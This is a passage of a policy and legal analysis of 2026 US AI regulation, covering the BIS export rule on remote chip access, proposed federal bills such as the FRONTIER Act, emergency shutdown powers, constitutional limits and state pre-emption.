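Investors might also sue a listed company such as Meta or Nvidia if it misled them about its safety controls. They would have to show that the statement was important to investors and that they lost money because of it, which would be difficult if the complaint were about a missed deadline. All these laws hold a company to what it said, so they would not help much against a company that had promised only weak safeguards and provided them.

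### Licences for chips that serve Chinese companies

Reports give different dates for the November export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it on 15 November and filed it for public inspection the next day. According to Morrison Foerster, it was published and took effect on 19 November. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not include an effective date. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

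The rule aims to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to get around limits on chip exports. A company now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, so they include a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company.

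Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that BIS uses to compare chips. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that function as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them.

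The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 1,000 H100s to serve local banks and later rents them all to a Chinese developer. The operator would need a licence for the new use, even if it had bought the chips from another Japanese company. Operators that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

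In 2009, BIS decided that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules. The new rule instead controls the chips, and export law lets BIS regulate a change in how someone uses a controlled item abroad. BIS can therefore place duties on data-centre operators without treating remote use as an export. This method probably does not work for chips that have never left the United States. Morrison Foerster also considers some of what BIS says about the legality of earlier arrangements open to dispute. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

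To comply, an operator must know who ultimately owns its customers and how much computing power each one uses. The rule therefore gives data centres abroad a reason to run checks like those the Commerce Department proposed for American cloud companies in 2024.

None of this requires a model to be safe. If Moonshot rented the 1,000 chips in Japan to offer Kimi K3, the operator would need a licence however well the model resisted jailbreaks. The operator would not need one under this provision if a Japanese company downloaded Kimi K3 and ran it on the same chips without a classifier. BIS could perhaps make a jailbreak test a condition of a licence, but the test would apply only to data centres that served companies from China and the other listed countries. It would not affect Claude or ChatGPT when their developers ran them for customers elsewhere.

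## 2026: bills to give a federal regulator the power, and the constitutional limits

Congress could give a federal agency clear power to set minimum safety requirements for hosted models, and members proposed several ways to do this in 2026. None had become law by early December. The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary take a dangerous model offline but would leave most judgements about ordinary safeguards to private verifiers. The Constitution would probably allow a minimum standard for safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks. Requiring approval before release would be more vulnerable in court, especially if officials could delay a decision indefinitely.

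### What members of Congress proposed

On 4 June, two days after the President's order on voluntary testing, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would have required large developers to write and carry out plans for managing risks before releasing new models. CAISI would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but its standards would have been voluntary.

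The draft would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the override made it harmful on balance. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

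Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The developer of an open model could not slow or stop copies that other people run.

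Senate negotiators had their own draft by September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care usually means an obligation to take reasonable precautions, so a court or agency would have to decide how resistant to jailbreaks a reasonable company's model should be. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level AI department, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

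Anthropic also circulated a bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would therefore rule before the shutdown, which would protect developers from a mistaken order but could delay action in an emergency.

Two stronger proposals appeared after the November elections. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would create federal safety requirements for frontier models. Companies would have to maintain safety frameworks and report incidents, and face civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still seeking advice on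 the bill's wording.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, he promises "much-needed oversight" of the most advanced AI development. The bill would reportedly require approval before release. In September's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had favoured requiring independent monitors inside all AI companies.

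| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate negotiators' draft (September) | SAFE AI Act outline (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | Publish and follow a risk framework; the largest developers also hire a licensed verifier | Duty of care | Meet federal safety requirements |
| Power to stop a model | Emergency order for an imminent catastrophic risk | Power to block unsafe models | Emergency order for a "serious and immediate danger" |
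| Effect on state laws | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Overrides state AI laws | Lets states go further |

### Who would have to comply with the FRONTIER Act

In its July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and divides them into three groups by their revenue and spending over the previous three years. Trahan revised the bill in November and reportedly kept the independent verifiers.

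| Developer | Threshold over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a risk framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the government |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

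A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

The bill would take effect gradually, except for its emergency powers, which have no such delay. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late August to write the first rules, and large developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks. Verifiers' assessments would become compulsory a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier with capacity to take on a client.

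Cloud hosts would have few duties. A company that only runs another developer's model is not a frontier developer, so it would not need a framework or a verifier. A verifier could demand records and system access from Anthropic, but the bill gives it no similar right against Amazon. Amazon keeps the logs for Claude on Bedrock, so the verifier might be unable to see how people were misusing the model there.

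### Whether the government could require a jailbreak score

Under the bill, verifiers would judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model that promised great medical advances could therefore have weaker safeguards than an equally dangerous model with fewer uses, whereas a fixed threshold would require the same of both.

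The Under Secretary could try to introduce a pass mark through the rules on frameworks. Under the bill, the official must set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could include a maximum success rate for jailbreak attempts. A developer must follow the framework it publishes, and breaking it could cost up to $1 million a day. But the bill mostly requires a framework to explain how the developer chooses and applies its own risk thresholds, so a company could argue that the official may decide what subjects a framework covers but not what score a model must reach.

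The Under Secretary could also use verifier licences to require safety tests. An applicant for a licence must describe the benchmarks and measurements it will use, and the Under Secretary may license it only if every part of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary could therefore refuse to license a verifier that had no serious jailbreak test. The largest developers would then have to take such a test, but it is less clear that they would have to pass it. A developer must report how it will respond to its verifier's recommendations, and the verifier must say whether that response is adequate. The bill lists no penalty for an inadequate response, although the Under Secretary may write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

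The clearest power to require a test score is in the section on emergencies. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that lacked "specified safeguards", and the order would have to state what the developer must do to have the suspension lifted. The requirement could be a test result, such as no more than one successful attack in 1,000 attempts. But the power applies only to a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". That covers more than it may first appear to, because only the risk has to be imminent, not the catastrophe. A court might still expect more evidence than a poor score.

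Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, defends this reliance on verifiers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than laws, so "freezing" perfect rules in place won't work. He wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". AI is indeed hard to measure, and even FAR.AI's automated grader missed nearly a quarter of successful jailbreaks.

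The bill is harder to reconcile with Freedman's second point. It makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except where a victim was killed or seriously injured and there is clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The main sanction for a careless verifier is losing its licence, which the Under Secretary must revoke if the models it verified turn out to have unacceptable safeguards. Developers also choose and presumably pay their verifiers, so a strict verifier might lose clients to a lenient one.

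### Emergency orders

The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger left no time for these steps. The order would last at most 45 days. To keep the model offline longer, the Secretary would have to make a full finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed.

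Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison. An order would also bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer continue the forbidden activity. A cloud host that kept serving the model on the developer's behalf would probably be liable, but someone who had independently downloaded an open model probably would not be, because they would not be acting with the developer.

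The bill would also bar all officials, including the President, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The Commerce Department could then no longer use an export letter for that purpose, but it might still send one for a different reason. It could argue that the military-intelligence risk it cited in June is not the same as a catastrophic risk, though a developer could sue to test that argument.

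The definition of catastrophic risk would also have affected the dispute over Fable 5. It excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". Under this exclusion, Anthropic could have relied on its claim that the flaws in Amazon's report were already known. Showing that Kimi K2.7 and other models could find the flaws would have helped less, because the exclusion does not count AI models as public sources.

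### A failed test a week before release

Suppose a very large developer plans to offer a new hosted model on 8 March. On 1 March, its verifier finds a universal jailbreak that gets the model to give detailed help with biological weapons.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the failure alone would not stop the release. The verifier would have seven days to report that its earlier favourable finding no longer held, so its report might arrive on release day. The developer would then have a week to respond, and the verifier would have another week to judge the response. The Under Secretary might not receive both documents until 29 March, three weeks after the public began using the model. If the developer had promised in its framework not to release a model with this weakness, the government could sue for a penalty and a court order.

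If the verifier instead thought the weakness posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, by 4 March. The Secretary could hear the developer and issue a provisional order on 7 March, the day before release. The order could last until 21 April. The developer could demand a hearing at once, but the Secretary would have until 6 April to decide. Until the Secretary replaced the order with a final one, courts could review it only on some constitutional claims.

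Under the SAFE AI outline, whether officials could stop a model's release would depend on the federal safety requirements. Maloy says that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a system is widely used. If the final text required companies to pass a test, releasing a model that hadn't passed would be illegal even without an emergency. Otherwise, officials would need to show a serious and immediate danger to stop the release.

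The MONITOR Act would reportedly require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Officials could refuse or delay approval until the developer had fixed the jailbreak and passed another test. The model would stay off the market until they approved it, whereas under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power it would go on sale on 8 March unless they intervened.

### Are a model's answers protected speech?

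The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment's protection of speech covers an AI model's answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expressive. Developers can argue that they make similar choices when they train a model to answer some questions and refuse others. The Court left open how far its reasoning applies to algorithms that only respond to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that choices about posts might not be expressive if a company leaves them to AI.

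Courts have been slow to extend the protection to AI output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. That right may be the better argument against a safety standard because it does not depend on whether a model can express anything, just as the right to read a chemistry textbook does not depend on whether its author is alive.

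If the First Amendment protects models' answers, a law that forbids some of them because of their subject must usually be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. A ban on detailed instructions for making a nerve agent would have a good chance of meeting that test. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals, and a developer with safeguards plainly does not. A law that made models refuse political questions, as China's standard does for some subjects, would almost certainly fail.

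The government would find it easier to defend limits on working attack code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but that its practical function can justify more regulation than ordinary writing. A rule limiting how often a jailbroken model writes functioning malware therefore looks more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a rule limiting how often it explains a known attack.

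A limit on false alarms might be harder to defend. A rule like China's 5% limit on refusals would force a company to provide answers it would rather withhold, and courts may regard that as compelled speech. Congress could avoid the problem by measuring false alarms and publishing the results without setting a limit.

The power to require approval before release is the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone has heard it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a judge. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to export licences for encryption source code and found the licensing system unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion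 to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any court settled whether such licensing was constitutional.

These cases may not control the result, because a model is more like a machine that can produce both films and weapons designs than like a film. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by setting a deadline for decisions, publishing the test and letting developers go to court immediately. It could also limit the test to the most dangerous abilities, so that officials could not reject a model for its politics.

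### Reports that companies would have to publish

Laws that make companies publish information can also violate the First Amendment. Courts generally uphold requirements to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service, under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A jailbreak success rate from a specified test probably qualifies. A developer could still argue that the figure misleads the public without context, especially if the test's graders make many mistakes.

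A duty to explain one's opinions is less certain to be constitutional. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A developer might likewise object to publishing its views on what counts as an acceptable risk of catastrophe. The comparison is imperfect, because biological weapons and loss of control are less politically contested than hate speech. A confidential report to regulators would also be easier to defend than a public one.

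### How much Congress could leave to an agency

Congress can let an agency set the score if the statute supplies a general policy and some limits. The Supreme Court has rarely found those missing. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld a law requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health". A law requiring an agency to set the jailbreak limits needed to prevent mass-casualty attacks would be at least as precise. The Court was similarly permissive in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

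After the tariff ruling of February 2026, Congress would still be wise to specify the agency's powers. A statute that lets an agency "promote AI safety" would invite a lawsuit as soon as the agency blocked a model. The agency's authority would be much harder to dispute if the statute let it set a maximum success rate for specified attacks and forbid the sale of models that exceed it.

A law that made private verifiers' opinions final could face a separate constitutional objection. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding labour terms for their competitors. The FRONTIER Act probably avoids this objection because the Under Secretary licenses the verifiers and approves their methods, and only the Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order.

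### A fair hearing before or after a shutdown

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take a company's property or liberty without due process, which normally means notice and a hearing beforehand. In an emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize food it considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue later.

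Courts decide how soon a later hearing must be held by weighing the harm to the company, the likelihood of a mistake and the government's need to act quickly. The government could justify an immediate shutdown if a jailbreak were already helping someone attack a hospital, but would find it harder if nobody had exploited the weakness and the developer could fix it in a few days.

The FRONTIER Act would give a developer better protection than Anthropic had in June. The Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show at the hearing that adequate evidence supported it. Final orders would be public, with sensitive passages removed.

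The limits on court review are more questionable. A provisional order could last more than twice as long as the June shutdown without a judge considering whether the Secretary had misunderstood the evidence. The Secretary, or someone the Secretary chose, would hold the hearing and might be reluctant to call the order a mistake.

The bill preserves lawsuits claiming that the emergency section, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It does not clearly preserve a claim that a particular order was unconstitutional, for instance because the Secretary wanted to punish a company for criticising the government. Retaliation of that kind was one of the claims Anthropic won against the Pentagon in California. Courts usually require very clear wording before finding that Congress has barred a constitutional claim, so a judge might still hear a challenge to a particular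 order. Congress could remove the doubt by allowing immediate review of every provisional order.

### The case for licensing and the replies to it

In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also called for compulsory independent audits. The groups cite the summer's incidents with AI agents and complain that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. The signatories include Consumer Reports and FAR.AI, which produces one of the tests that such a standard might use.

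A licence requirement would let the government check a model before anyone could misuse it, which standards and fines cannot do. This check matters less for a hosted model than for an open one, because the developer can repair or withdraw a hosted model. But an attacker may need only one good answer about a biological weapon, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not stop the attacker from using that answer.

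Opponents worry that large companies would capture the regulator and use it to exclude competitors. A company with hundreds of lawyers can survive a slow license application more easily than a new one with twenty employees. Licensing has long had support within the industry, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated it for powerful models. Supporters can answer that a high threshold spares small companies. The FRONTIER Act's framework duties, for example, begin only after a developer has spent $1 billion in three years, and its sponsors promote this as protection for smaller innovators, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

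That reply deals with the cost of applying but not with influence over the rules. Only a few companies know how the most advanced models work, so a regulator will have to hire from them and rely on their advice. The independence rules for verifiers would help, as would publishing test methods, but the regulator would still depend on those companies.

How long testing delays a model's release depends partly on CAISI's funding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that compulsory pre-release assessment is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The June draft's $100 million a year would come to $5 million per model if five developers each released four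 models a year that needed testing and CAISI spent the money on nothing else.

Congress could also set a deadline, after which a developer could release its model unless the agency had objected. A short deadline would protect developers from a slow agency, but an overworked agency might not object to a dangerous model in time. A long deadline would delay security fixes, so the law would have to exempt small updates or let the agency approve them quickly.

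The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the White House's secret testing framework support the fear of favouritism. An administration with a licensing power could delay one company's model for months and approve a friendlier competitor's in a week. Supporters of licensing can reply that officials already have this kind of influence, without the limits a statute would provide. That reply seems right if the statute includes a public test, written reasons and a quick appeal. A licence that depended on an official's general view of safety would make the favouritism problem worse.

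The other common objection is that delays would help China catch up. But Chinese companies already have to test and file their public services, though the safety requirements for catastrophic misuse are much less demanding. An American licensing law could also cover Chinese hosted models sold in the United States, as the FRONTIER Act's definitions appear to do. The objection is more convincing for openly downloadable models, since American customers could switch to a Chinese one that no American official had tested. American developers would lose more ground the longer the delay, but a delay of about two weeks, like that of GPT-5.6, is unlikely to decide the competition.

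A binding standard for developers' safeguards would not necessarily require a licence. Congress could publish a pass mark, make developers certify that each model meets it, and set heavy penalties for wrong certifications. Developers could then release models without waiting for approval, and officials could test the finished service anonymously. This would probably suit most hosted models, with approval before release required only for those that could give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons.

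### State laws and the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not become law by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override a presidential veto. President Trump rejected mandatory licensing in his June order, though his September accord with developers left open the possibility of turning its commitments into law.

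Federal pre-emption of state law is likely to remain the hardest issue to settle. Developers and their allies want one set of rules for the whole country. The administration has also sought to restrain the states, but some Republicans object. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

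The FRONTIER Act is written to override state law only on particular subjects. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. They could still enforce general consumer-protection laws, so California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue. The list does not clearly cover a state law that punishes developers whose models exceed a maximum jailbreak rate, provided the state requires no outside certificate or report. Sponsors who want a uniform national standard would probably close this gap, though states that want stricter rules would have reason to oppose the change.

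The SAFE AI Act would leave the states free to adopt stronger protections. Maloy, its Republican sponsor, wants room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Leaving states this freedom may attract members of both parties who would reject a federal override, but it gives developers less reason to support the bill. A compromise might override state safety standards only where a federal agency had already set a binding one.
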